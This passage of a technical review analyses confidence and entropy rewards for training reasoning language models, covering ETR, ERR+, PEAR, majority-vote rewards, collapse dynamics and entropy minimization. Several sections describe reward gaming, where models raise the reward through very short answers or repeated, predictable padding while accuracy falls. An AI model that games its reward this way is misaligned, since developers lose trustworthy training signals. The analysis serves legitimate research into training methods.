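Jiang and colleagues turned this finding into a training reward, and others have done the same with related ones. The obvious reward is the sum of all the changes in entropy, counting falls as positive and rises as negative. For the steady trace in the first table, this gives

$$(1.2-0.9)+(0.9-0.6)+(0.6-0.3)=0.9.$$

The 0.9 and 0.6 in the middle cancel, leaving only the first value minus the last. The back-and-forth trace gives 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.9, which is also 0.9. All four traces get the same reward, because they all start at 1.2 and end at 0.3.

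Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, avoid this with a running total that carries over 90% of its value from step to step. If $H_t$ is the entropy at step $t$ of a trace with $T$ steps, their Entropy Trend Reward is

$$S_t = 0.9\,S_{t-1}+(H_{t-1}-H_t),\qquad R=\sum_{t=2}^{T}S_t,$$

with $S_1=0$. For the steady trace, the running totals are 0.3, 0.57 and 0.813, which add up to 1.68. An early fall counts in every later total, so it earns more than a late one. The last column below shows another solution, close to the one in ERR+, which counts only the falls and ignores the rises.

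| Course of entropy | Sum of all changes | Entropy Trend Reward | Sum of falls only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 0.9 | 1.68 | 0.9 |
| Early commitment | 0.9 | 2.44 | 0.9 |
| Late commitment | 0.9 | 0.48 | 1.2 |
| Back and forth | 0.9 | 1.63 | 1.8 |

Entropy Trend Reward strongly favors early commitment, and the trace that explores longest gets the lowest score. It hardly distinguishes a steady fall from going back and forth. Rearranging the sum shows why:

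$$R=\sum_{t=2}^{T}0.9^{\,T-t}\,(H_1-H_t).$$

The reward compares each later step with the first and gives the final steps the most weight, so it still rewards low entropy, but mainly at the end of the trace. In a long trace, the model can explore early on with little effect on the reward, since a step 50 places before the end has a weight of only 0.005.

Xiong and colleagues measured entropy over whole steps and rewarded traces in which it trended downward. They chose this reward because traces with a stronger downward trend were shorter, not because they were more often right. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and gave the entropy bonus only to right answers. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 68.0%, and average length fell from about 8,500 tokens to 2,700.

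Some of this gain may come from finishing within the token limit. Before training, the model scored 24.2% on GPQA Diamond, about what guessing among four options would score. Its responses averaged 11,300 tokens with a limit of 16,384, so many were probably cut off before giving an answer.

When Xiong and colleagues replaced the trend reward with the simple sum of changes, average accuracy was 63.4%, and the traces stayed much longer. This suggests the running total matters. It is less clear whether the trend reward works better than directly minimizing average entropy. On AIME 2024, the trend reward scored 56.7% and minimizing entropy scored 43.3%, a difference of four problems, but on GPQA Diamond the trend reward scored slightly lower, at 37.4% against 38.3%.

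Measuring entropy at every token instead of every step lowered average accuracy to 56.3%. Xiong and colleagues attribute the drop to entropy changes that reflect wording more than reasoning.

### Rewarding only the falls

ERR+ does use changes between single tokens. In its first phase, a right trace with $n$ thinking tokens earns

$$\min\left(1+0.3\,\frac{\text{sum of falls}}{\log(n+1)},\ 1.5\right),$$

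where falls smaller than 0.01 nats don't count. Rises cost nothing, so a model could in principle earn more by making its entropy go up and down. Jiang and colleagues looked for this and found that total rises and total falls stayed about equal during training. But they have to be about equal, because they differ only by the gap between the first and last values. The number of changes in direction fell from 1,013 to 610 per trace on GSM8K, but the traces became shorter in about the same proportion. So there is no sign of extra cycling, though the check is less reassuring than it looks.

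The cap is a bigger problem because, with the published settings, it would give nearly every correct trace the same maximum bonus, so the reward could not favor one correct trace over another. After the first phase, the falls in an average GSM8K trace of 1,612 tokens totaled about 281 nats. The formula gives a bonus of about 11.4 for this, but the cap limits it to 0.5.

Jiang and colleagues also tried dividing the sum by $n$ instead of by the logarithm. The bonus would then be about 0.05, well below the cap, so it could differ between traces. Average accuracy after training with this version was 48.6%, compared with 63.0% before training.

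The full method did better, but it has a second phase that rewards right answers that are shorter than others to the same problem. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it averaged 68.4% on five benchmarks in the best run and 66.1% over four runs, compared with 64.2% for GRPO with only a correctness reward. Given the cap, it is hard to attribute this gain to the entropy drops.

### Thinking and answering as separate phases

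PEAR treats the reasoning and the written answer differently. Huang, Lu and Zhang (2025), in *PEAR*, found that entropy was higher in the thinking phase than in the answer that follows it, and that models with higher entropy wrote longer responses. Their reward subtracts a penalty from the score of each right response:

$$P=\max(0,\ \bar H_{\text{think}}-\alpha\,\bar H_{\text{answer}}).$$

The two terms are the average token entropies of the thinking and answer phases, and $\alpha$ is 1 in the main experiments. If thinking has an average entropy of 0.5 and the answer 0.2, the penalty is 0.3. The model can reduce it by being more certain while it thinks or less certain while it answers, which is the opposite of exploring first and committing at the end.

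PEAR shortened three models' responses by 38% to 59% but didn't make them more accurate. The table compares average results on four mathematics benchmarks for PEAR and for GRPO with only a correctness reward.

| Model | Before training | Correctness only | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 64.4% | 66.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.1% | 83.1% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 84.4% | 83.1% |

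Ignoring entropy in the answer ($\alpha=0$) lowered accuracy for Qwen3-4B, and penalizing it as well ($\alpha=-1$) lowered accuracy further. Huang and colleagues think the model needs some flexibility when it writes the answer. This is some evidence against lowering entropy everywhere, even at the end of the trace, where low entropy is most closely linked to correctness.

Results for PEAR vary widely between papers. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, Huang and colleagues report 56.7% after training, Jiang and colleagues 33.3%, and Xiong and colleagues 70.0%. Training data and sampling settings differed between the papers, but a range of 11 problems out of 30 makes it hard to rank these methods by their scores.

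### What the correctness reward contributes

Entropy Trend Reward, ERR+ and PEAR all require the correct answer. They apply the entropy term only to correct traces, so it affects which of those traces the model becomes more likely to produce. The checker is what trains the model to produce correct traces rather than wrong ones. The methods' gains therefore don't show that confidence alone is enough.

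Xiong and colleagues tested this by removing the correctness reward. The model learned to become certain quickly, and its responses on MATH500 shrank to about 700 tokens, but its average accuracy fell to 49.2%, below the 58.1% it had before training.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* is the exception, since its reward is computed without the correct answers. The reward averages entropy over every token in the response, although in the paper's own comparison, the model's confidence during the first part of the response was only weakly related to accuracy.

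## What happens when a model is rewarded for being confident?

Choosing the most confident of several traces does not change the model, so a bad choice affects only one answer. Rewarding confidence during training changes the model, which then generates and scores the next batch of traces. If a wrong answer earns the higher reward, it becomes more common in the traces used for the next round of training.

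Training can also move the model towards text it rarely wrote before. Most of the AUROCs reported so far describe traces from models not trained for confidence. A score that ranks those traces fairly well may still be highest for a two-line answer or for the same sentence repeated a hundred times. That hardly matters when choosing among ordinary traces, but training makes whatever scores highest more common.

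### How a majority-vote reward sharpens a model

He and colleagues work through the simplest case. A trace earns 1 if it gives the majority answer and 0 otherwise. In each round $k$, training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model $\pi_k$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k).$$

This problem has a known solution, which reweights each trace by its reward:

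$$\pi_{k+1}(y)\propto\pi_k(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The probability of every trace with the majority answer grows by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling, and the other traces keep their weight. If $p_k$ is the total probability of the majority answer, then

$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

Each idealized round therefore multiplies the odds of the favored answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the favored answer is a wrong one that starts at 40%, while the right answer starts at 35% and other wrong answers share the remaining 25%. After one round, the odds of the favored answer rise from 0.67 to 1.81, which is a probability of 64%. The last column shows what the same update would do if a checker rewarded the right answer instead.

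| Round | Favored wrong answer | Right answer | Right answer, with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 35% |
| 1 | 64% | 20.7% | 59% |
| 2 | 83% | 9.8% | 80% |
| 3 | 93% | 4.1% | 92% |
| 4 | 97% | 1.6% | 97% |

Rewarding a model for being confident causes sharpening, which means that training moves probability towards what the model already favors, whether or not it is correct. If a wrong answer starts 5 percentage points ahead of the right one, that lead is enough for training to all but eliminate the right answer.

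Sharpening each problem separately would not make a model worse on average, though. In the limit, the model always gives the answer that was most common at the start, so it is as accurate as a majority vote over the original model's answers, which is usually more accurate than a single trace. The derivation explains why errors become permanent, but not why overall accuracy would fall.

### What the derivation assumes

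The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update moves the model at least some minimum fraction of the way to the idealized target. He et al. tested both assumptions on four problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 traces per step. The majority answer stayed the same, and its share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. But their main experiments used only eight traces per problem. With so few, the right answer in the example would win the vote about a third of the time, so luck in the first few rounds could decide which answer takes over.

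The compounding also depends on measuring the penalty from the previous round's model. If training measured it from the original model instead, the favored answer in the example would stop at 64%. This matters little in practice because the default runs had no penalty. When He and colleagues added one, they set $\beta$ to 0.005, which makes $e^{1/\beta}$ about $10^{87}$. A penalty this weak allows almost complete sharpening, which may be why it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. The formula predicts the direction of training better than its speed.

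For other rewards, He and colleagues sketch a proof that requires a more probable trace always to earn a higher reward, so that the gap between two traces keeps widening. This condition holds when the reward is the probability of the whole trace, but it can fail when the reward is an average over tokens. A trace of 10 tokens with probability 0.5 each is about 37 times as probable as one of 100 tokens with probability 0.9 each, yet its mean log-probability is lower (−0.69 against −0.11). He and colleagues say that self-certainty needs a separate analysis, because the model's next-token distributions can be far from uniform even in an improbable trace.

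Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, prove a weaker result that does cover self-certainty. In a simplified model that stores separate probabilities for every context, rewarding self-certainty lowers entropy, to a first approximation. They prove the same for mean log-probability, and for mean token entropy it follows from the definition. But lower entropy doesn't guarantee that the model settles on its original majority answer. A real network also uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one problem can change its answers to others.

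### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with the majority-vote reward. They compared it with a model trained by ordinary RLVR, which uses the correct answers, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaging accuracy over 32 answers per problem. Early in training, the majority-vote model matched or beat the RLVR model. Later, its majority-vote reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern this report calls collapse.

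Tuning affected how soon the model collapsed more than whether it collapsed. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the number of traces per problem, the KL penalty and the size of the mini-batches (the portions of a batch used for each update). With the smallest mini-batches, the model collapsed within 20 steps. When they combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, it still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

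A vote among more traces gives a more reliable answer when the model stays fixed, but larger votes led to collapse when used as a reward in training. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 traces and within 220 with 16. With eight or fewer, it stayed stable for a full pass through the data. He and colleagues think a larger vote identifies the model's favored answer more consistently and so reinforces it faster.

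### Different rewards, different failures

The rewards also differ in how training ends. He and colleagues tuned five of them separately on the same model and data:

| Reward | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole trace | Very short answers |
| Negative mean token entropy | Repetition |
| Mean log-probability | Repetition |

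The short answers follow from multiplying token probabilities, which favors short traces. Leaving out reasoning is the easiest way to raise the reward.

Averaging entropy over tokens removes that advantage but favors traces padded with predictable text. If a trace of 1,000 tokens has a mean entropy of 0.4 nats, adding 1,000 tokens of repeated text at 0.01 nats each lowers the mean to about 0.2 without improving the reasoning. A majority vote avoids this problem because it depends only on final answers.

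Self-certainty was unusually stable, with results that barely depended on the number of traces or the mini-batch size, but it improved accuracy less than other rewards did. In the runs that varied the number of traces, He and colleagues describe neither collapse nor significant improvement, which fits poorly with their conclusion that every method's performance rises and then falls.

### Training on one problem at a time

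To see what happens to individual answers, He and colleagues trained the same model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH500, with mean log-probability as the reward. Each run had 100 passes and eight traces per pass. They tracked the model's answer under greedy decoding.

Correctness changed in only three of the 25 runs. Two wrong answers became right, and one right answer became wrong. In the other 22, the model grew more confident in the answer it already gave. The outcome depended on whether the highest-scoring trace was usually right. It was for both problems that improved, even though the greedy answer was wrong at first. For the problem that got worse, the highest-scoring trace alternated between right and wrong. So rewarding confidence can correct a mistake if confidence ranks the traces for that problem well, but some models are more confident in wrong answers than in right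 ones before training starts.

A more surprising result came from six problems where the highest-scoring trace was mostly wrong. He and colleagues trained the model on each of these separately and tested it on two other problems. The model became more confident in its wrong answers to the training problems, but its answers to both test problems changed from wrong to right. This is weak evidence, because the model had previously improved on both test problems when trained on them directly, so He and colleagues knew that sharpening helped there.

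A larger test supports the same conclusion. He et al. selected 32 problems on which the most common answer among 64 traces was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. Training may have strengthened habits that help on any problem, such as finishing the solution and stating a clear answer, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

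Training on one problem can change a model's answers to others, and this can even make the model more accurate than its original majority vote. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without giving it the correct answers, then tested it on the same problems. After training, a single trace was right 68.1% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a vote among 1,024 traces from the original model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 48.9% and 37.3%. Sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately could not produce these gains, so the majority answer must have changed on several problems, contrary to the proof's first assumption, and in these runs the changes improved accuracy overall.

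### Where the early gains come from

Zhang and colleagues find that much of the early gain can come from formatting. They trained on 7,500 problems from MATH and tested models every 20 steps. These are the results with self-certainty as the reward:

| Model and benchmark | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
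| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 64.9% | 77.8% | 75.6% | 70.1% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MATH500 | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 86.0% | 82.1% | 80.2% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 26.5% | 74.2% | 77.2% | 77.8% | 77.9% |

The base model improved for about 20 steps and then declined. The instruction-tuned version of the same model got worse from the start.

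Zhang and colleagues checked separately whether the base model had the right answer and whether it used the required format. Before training, it had the right answer to 291 MATH500 problems, but 31 of these were in the wrong format and scored nothing. After 20 steps, it had 289 right answers, with only one in the wrong format. The score therefore rose by almost 6 points, although the model solved no more problems. After 40 steps, it had 261 right answers. (*No Free Lunch* gives 235 in its text, but that is the number of wrong answers in its table.) An instruction-tuned model already follows the format, so it has less to gain.

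Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to their initial entropy. They mixed the weights of the base and instruction-tuned models in various proportions and trained each mixture. Mixtures with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned weights started with entropies of 0.49 or more and improved considerably. At 20%, entropy started at 0.44 and accuracy hardly improved. But mixing also changes how well a model follows the format, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of entropy. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the later decline to the loss of words such as "but" and "wait".

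The timing varied more with other rewards. When Qwen3-4B was trained on token entropy, its MATH500 score rose from 59.1% to 79.8% by step 60 and was still 78.8% at step 80. In the same run, its AIME 2025 score fell from 50% to 31%, so the MATH500 scores alone would have made the training look successful.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extensive mathematical training, was still improving on both benchmarks after 80 steps with self-certainty as the reward. Zhang and colleagues think its knowledge of mathematics protects it from overconfidence. But their longest runs were short compared with the 1,000 steps it took for collapse to appear in He and colleagues' most stable setting.

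### Confidence rewards for code

Because majority voting rarely works for programs, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* tests only certainty-based rewards. Its main model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, trained on 6,753 programming problems with 16 traces per problem. One of the four rewards is the probability gap, the average difference in probability between the two most likely tokens. The table shows LiveCodeBench accuracy and response length at the end of training.

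| Reward | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Final length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% | 9.3% | about 600 tokens |
| Token entropy | 16.6% | 13.9% | about 8,100 tokens |
| Mean log-probability | 15.1% | 13.9% | about 8,000 tokens |
| Probability gap | 15.0% | 13.3% | about 8,180 tokens |

GRPO with real tests reached 15.4% after 100 steps. Token entropy did slightly better than that at step 30, but the advantage didn't last.

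The study reports response length inconsistently. In its main text, all four rewards shorten responses from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer by step 100. In its appendix, which is the source of the figures above, three of the rewards instead lengthen responses almost to the 8,192-token limit. The same three rewards produced short responses with 8 or 12 traces per problem. Apparently, a model can become nearly certain of every token either by stopping early or by writing almost to the limit.

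Self-certainty was among the slowest rewards to fail in mathematics, but here it reduced accuracy the most. The same distilled model had stayed stable in mathematics when He and colleagues trained it with a majority vote, and more than 80% of the rewards matched the correct ones throughout training. Stability therefore depends on the task and the reward as well as the model.

Training on confidence also made some problems harder to solve even with many attempts. With the probability gap as the reward, the share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 76.7% at step 80 to 60.0% at step 105, so there were fewer problems on which a vote among the attempts could pick the correct answer.

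A short period of confidence training might still reduce the number of real tests needed. When GRPO with real tests started from the self-certainty model at step 50, 40 steps brought accuracy to 15.1%, close to the 15.4% of GRPO from scratch. Starting from step 80 or 105 brought accuracy to only 12.5% or 12.0%. Models trained on token entropy could still recover after longer confidence training, reaching 14.8% from step 105, compared with 15.1% from step 50.

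### Removing the wrong labels

If wrong majority answers cause the collapse, removing them should prevent it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested this on Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They compared training each model with correct answers, with majority answers, and with majority answers after masking the wrong ones, so that those problems did not affect the update. Accuracy soon collapsed with the unmasked majority answers but remained stable with masking.

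The share of correct majority answers was already falling before the sharp drop in accuracy. This suggests a loop in which wrong rewards make the model worse and the worse model produces more wrong rewards. Masking breaks the loop, which identifies a cause of the collapse, but it can't be used to prevent collapse in training without labels because it requires knowing the correct answers.

Wang and colleagues then tested how much a limited number of correct answers would help. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. "Random" means correct answers for a random 20% of problems and majority answers for the rest.

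| Model | Before training | Majority answers | Random | CARE | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.7% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Adding correct answers for a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference. Training on only that fifth worked better than also adding majority answers for the rest, so the wrong majority answers hurt more than the correct ones helped.

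Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, also uses correct answers for 20% of the problems. It trains small classifiers to predict which majority answers are reliable and which wrong ones would distort the update most. It keeps the reliable majority answers, requests correct answers for the most harmful cases and drops the remaining problems. With this method, the 8-billion-parameter model scored within a point of what it achieved when trained with all the correct answers. This shows that majority answers can be useful in training if something filters out enough of the wrong ones, but the filter has to learn from correct answers.

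### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

The number of training problems also affects whether a model collapses. Wrong labels alone can't explain the collapse, because the model trained on 32 wrongly answered problems without collapsing. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on subsets of different sizes, it stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same with all three random seeds. He and colleagues suggest that training on a few problems changes the model only locally, while training on many shifts its general behavior.

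Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns this idea into a mathematical model. There are $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, plus and minus. Half the problems initially favor plus and half favor minus. The log-odds of plus on problem $i$ are

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ affects only that problem, $v$ affects all of them, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. In a language model, $v$ could be a habit such as preferring short answers or a particular number.

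If $p$ is the probability of plus, a majority-vote reward with three samples pushes the log-odds by an average amount proportional to

$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The push is towards plus when $p$ is above one half and towards minus when it is below. At first the pushes on $v$ cancel, because equal numbers of problems favor each answer. Sampling noise then shifts $v$ slightly, say towards plus. The model becomes a little more confident on problems that favor plus and a little less confident on those that favor minus.

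While the favored answer has a probability below 79%, the push gets stronger as confidence grows. The plus problems therefore push $v$ harder than the minus problems do, and the shift grows. Above 79%, the push weakens as confidence grows, so the shift shrinks.

Collapse is thus a race. Each problem has to become confident before the shared shift overturns its answer. With more problems, training returns to each one less often, while every problem keeps adding to $v$. Ding's formula for the critical number of problems, with a constant from simulations, is

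$$N_c\approx\frac{2.64}{\lambda^2\,\ln(0.096/F_0)},$$

where $F_0$ is the size of the push at the start. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the favored answers start at 62%, then $F_0$ is 0.058 and the formula gives about 510 problems. The simulations gave 536. With the same $\lambda$, the critical number was 189 when the favored answers started at 54% and 8,740 when they started at 75%. Above 79%, the simulated model never collapsed, even after training ten times as long.

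In the simulated runs that collapsed, the model came to give the same answer to every problem. Accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the reward rose to almost 1. Such a collapse can turn right majority answers into wrong ones, which could not happen in the single-problem derivation. The similarity between 536 problems and the threshold that He and colleagues found means little, because Ding chose $\lambda$ freely and nobody has measured it in a language model.

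### Is collapse inevitable?

He and colleagues call collapse inevitable, while Ding's simulations suggest that a sufficiently confident model is safe. Neither conclusion holds in general.

Ding tested this explanation on a small neural network that had to decide which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. Ding trained the network briefly with correct answers, then with majority votes. A version designed to remove the shared shift never collapsed, and putting a shared shift back in restored collapse, which is good evidence for the mechanism. But one ordinary network that started with almost every problem outside the dangerous range still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. In the mathematical model, the influence of one problem on another stays fixed, whereas real networks learn new features as they train. Ding did not test any pretrained language model.

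Even in the simulations, confidence only keeps a model from shifting to a common answer. If the model starts with 90% of its probability on a wrong answer to a problem, it keeps that answer and becomes more certain of it.

Ding also tried rewarding the network for using both answers about equally often across problems. In the simulations, this prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the network, the answers stayed balanced but came to follow a pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell to chance. Checking that a model gives varied answers therefore does not rule out collapse.

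The evidence that collapse is inevitable also has gaps. Most of it comes from one small base model, and there are exceptions, including runs with small training sets, the distilled model in mathematics, and some runs with self-certainty. Those runs were finite, so they don't prove lasting stability. Greater size doesn't seem to delay collapse, at least among small models. Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama variant collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart.

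The experiments do support the conclusion that long training on many problems usually ends badly, often after a useful early gain. The reward can't be used to detect the decline, because it keeps rising. He and colleagues propose using the time a model takes to collapse to predict how much it would gain from ordinary RLVR, and the two were strongly related across seven models. They describe this measurement as needing no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards agree with the true ones, which can't be found without the correct answers. Anyone using confidence as a reward will need at least a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training.

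## Should low entropy be rewarded at every token?

Most of the confidence rewards described so far treat every token in a trace alike, whether the model was certain of it or could easily have written something else. But they can lower entropy much more at the uncertain tokens, because entropy is already close to zero where the model is certain.

### Where a uniform objective acts

In the Qwen3-8B traces that Wang and colleagues measured, the highest-entropy fifth of tokens adds at least 0.134 nats to the average entropy, and the lowest-entropy half adds at most 0.005. Even if training reduced the entropy of every token in that half to zero, the average would fall by less than 4%. Any larger fall has to come from the higher-entropy tokens.

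The gradient shows which of those positions change most. (The derivation below and the bounds above are this report's own calculations, not results from the papers.) Take a position with two possible tokens, whose probabilities are $p$ and $1-p$. The gap between their logits is $g=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Since $dH/dp=-g$ and $dp/dg=p(1-p)$, a small step that lowers entropy widens the gap in proportion to

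$$-\frac{dH}{dg}=p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Probability of the likelier token | Entropy | Pull on the logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.097 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.222 |
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.140 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

When the model is choosing between two tokens, the pull toward the likelier one is zero at an even split, because neither is likelier. It peaks when the likelier token has a probability of about 0.82 and almost vanishes when the model is nearly certain. A two-way choice where the model leans one way therefore changes more than a near tie, although the near tie has higher entropy. With more candidates, the pull can also be strong at very uncertain positions. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and three others have 0.1 each, the entropy is 0.94 nats and the pull on the leading token's logit is 0.41.

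The formula doesn't depend on whether the most likely token is right. In the earlier example of moving a term across an equals sign, the model gave the correct plus sign a probability of 0.95, so minimizing entropy would make the mistake rarer. If it had given the minus sign that probability instead, minimizing entropy would reinforce the mistake just as strongly.

### Entropy as a loss and as a reward

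This calculation applies to a direct entropy loss, which lowers the entropy at each position by differentiating it. A reward for low entropy works differently, because it goes to the whole trace. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, tested both. For a trace $y$ with token entropies $H_t$, and leaving out the baseline that the reward version subtracts, the two updates follow

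$$\text{loss: } -\sum_t\nabla H_t,\qquad \text{reward: } -\Big(\sum_t H_t\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y).$$

The entropy loss gives each position a gradient that depends only on that position's distribution, while the reward multiplies every token's update in a trace by the same number. If the model is evenly split between "so" and "thus", the loss doesn't favor either word. But if the trace with "thus" happens to have less total entropy than the others in its group, the reward makes "thus" more likely, along with every other token in that trace.

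The reward also has an advantage over the loss because it gives some credit to an early choice that leads to a more certain continuation. The loss ignores how one token affects later positions. By the product rule, the exact gradient of expected total entropy is the sum of the two methods' gradients, so each method follows only part of it. Agarwal and colleagues also tested a third version that rewards the log-probability of the whole trace, and its average update equals the full gradient. Both rewards add up over the trace without dividing by length, so they tend to favor shorter traces.

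### The case for minimizing entropy everywhere

Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 math problems and a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 25,000 programming problems. For comparison, they trained the same models with correct answers, using GRPO and RLOO. RLOO is a similar method to GRPO that compares each trace with the average of the others in its group. The table shows average accuracy on five math and two coding benchmarks.

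| Training | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| Direct entropy loss | 40.2% | 22.8% |
| Reward for low token entropy | 42.9% | 27.0% |
| Reward for log-probability of the trace | 41.6% | 26.4% |
| Reward for agreement among answers | 40.7% | – |
| GRPO with correct answers | 42.1% | 25.4% |
| RLOO with correct answers | 43.9% | 27.5% |

The reward for low token entropy beat GRPO without using any correct answers in its updates. RLOO is the fairer comparison because it uses the same baseline as the entropy rewards. It scored 1.0 points higher than the token-entropy reward in mathematics and 0.5 points higher in coding, a small advantage for using 60,000 labeled problems. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the model could already do much of this reasoning and that entropy minimization brings it out.

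The direct loss used about a thirteenth of the computation because it needs only one trace per problem. It was also less reliable, with accuracy falling from 15.6% to 14.4% on AIME 2024 and from 18.4% to 17.2% on LiveCodeBench.

Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop each reinforcement learning run. Accuracy often rises early under a confidence reward and collapses later, so their results show how good a model can get before the collapse but don't show that it is safe to continue training.

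They also say the method works only if the model is already capable at the task and its confidence correlates with correctness. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seems to fail the first condition in mathematics. RLOO with correct answers raised its average on the five mathematics benchmarks from 19.6% to 25.6%, while the three entropy methods reached only 19.9% to 20.5%. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, all three lowered its accuracy from 22.4% to 19.1% or less. The second condition fails on a task that asks the model to predict whether a particular person would agree with a statement, given other statements about that person's values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.9% on this task before training and 66.0% to 66.3% after.

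### Lowering entropy without training

Agarwal and colleagues also lowered entropy while the model was writing, without changing its weights. Before sampling each token, their method adjusts the logits with 5 to 15 small gradient steps, stopping once entropy reaches a floor. Floors between 0.1 and 0.5 nats worked best. The method leaves positions that start below the floor unchanged and never makes an uncertain one completely certain.

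This raised average mathematics accuracy by 1.5 to 2.2 points for three instruction-tuned models. For two of them, adjusting the sampling temperature at each position to lower entropy worked better. The largest claim is about SciCode, a set of hard scientific programming problems, where Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct went from 4.6% to 10.7% and passed GPT-4o's 9.2%. SciCode has 65 main test problems, so the model solved about four more than before and one more than GPT-4o.

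These gains seem to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that lowering the temperature at uncertain tokens reduced accuracy on AIME. But their model wrote long chains of thought, in which it may need some variety to recover from a failed approach. The instruction-tuned models wrote shorter solutions, and they gained at most two problems out of 30 on AIME.

### What the early gains can't show

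*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding from about ten training steps on a single problem without its answer. The 7-billion-parameter model was pretrained from scratch on data checked for overlap with the benchmarks, so leaked test questions can't explain the result. A model can hardly learn new mathematics from one unanswered problem, so the gain must come mostly from changing how it uses what it already knows.

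Training a model to raise entropy can produce a similar gain. Wang's blog post *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* examines an earlier experiment in which training only to raise entropy, with no reward for right answers, improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH500 by 27.4 points. According to Agarwal and colleagues, such training doesn't converge and eventually collapses. If raising and lowering entropy can both help at first, an early gain from lowering it is weak evidence that low entropy marks good reasoning. Both kinds of training may correct the same superficial problem, such as answers in the wrong format.

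### What lower entropy costs

The main argument against rewarding low entropy at every token is that a model needs varied traces to learn from. If all eight traces for a problem are the same, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, and a better solution that the model never samples can't earn a reward.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how entropy and accuracy change together in ordinary RLVR. They trained 11 base models from four families with correct answers and no entropy term. In every run, accuracy $R$ closely followed

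$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $H$ is average token entropy, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. With $a=0.25$ and $b=0.80$, for example, accuracy is 34% at an entropy of 0.6 nats, 49% at 0.2 and 55% at zero. Once entropy reaches zero, accuracy can't rise above $b-a$.

The first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. The relationship between entropy and accuracy is regular enough to extrapolate. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 36 steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

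The formula gives the highest accuracy when entropy is zero, but that does not by itself justify minimizing entropy. In these runs, entropy fell because training made successful traces more likely. A reward for low entropy reduces variety whether or not accuracy improves.

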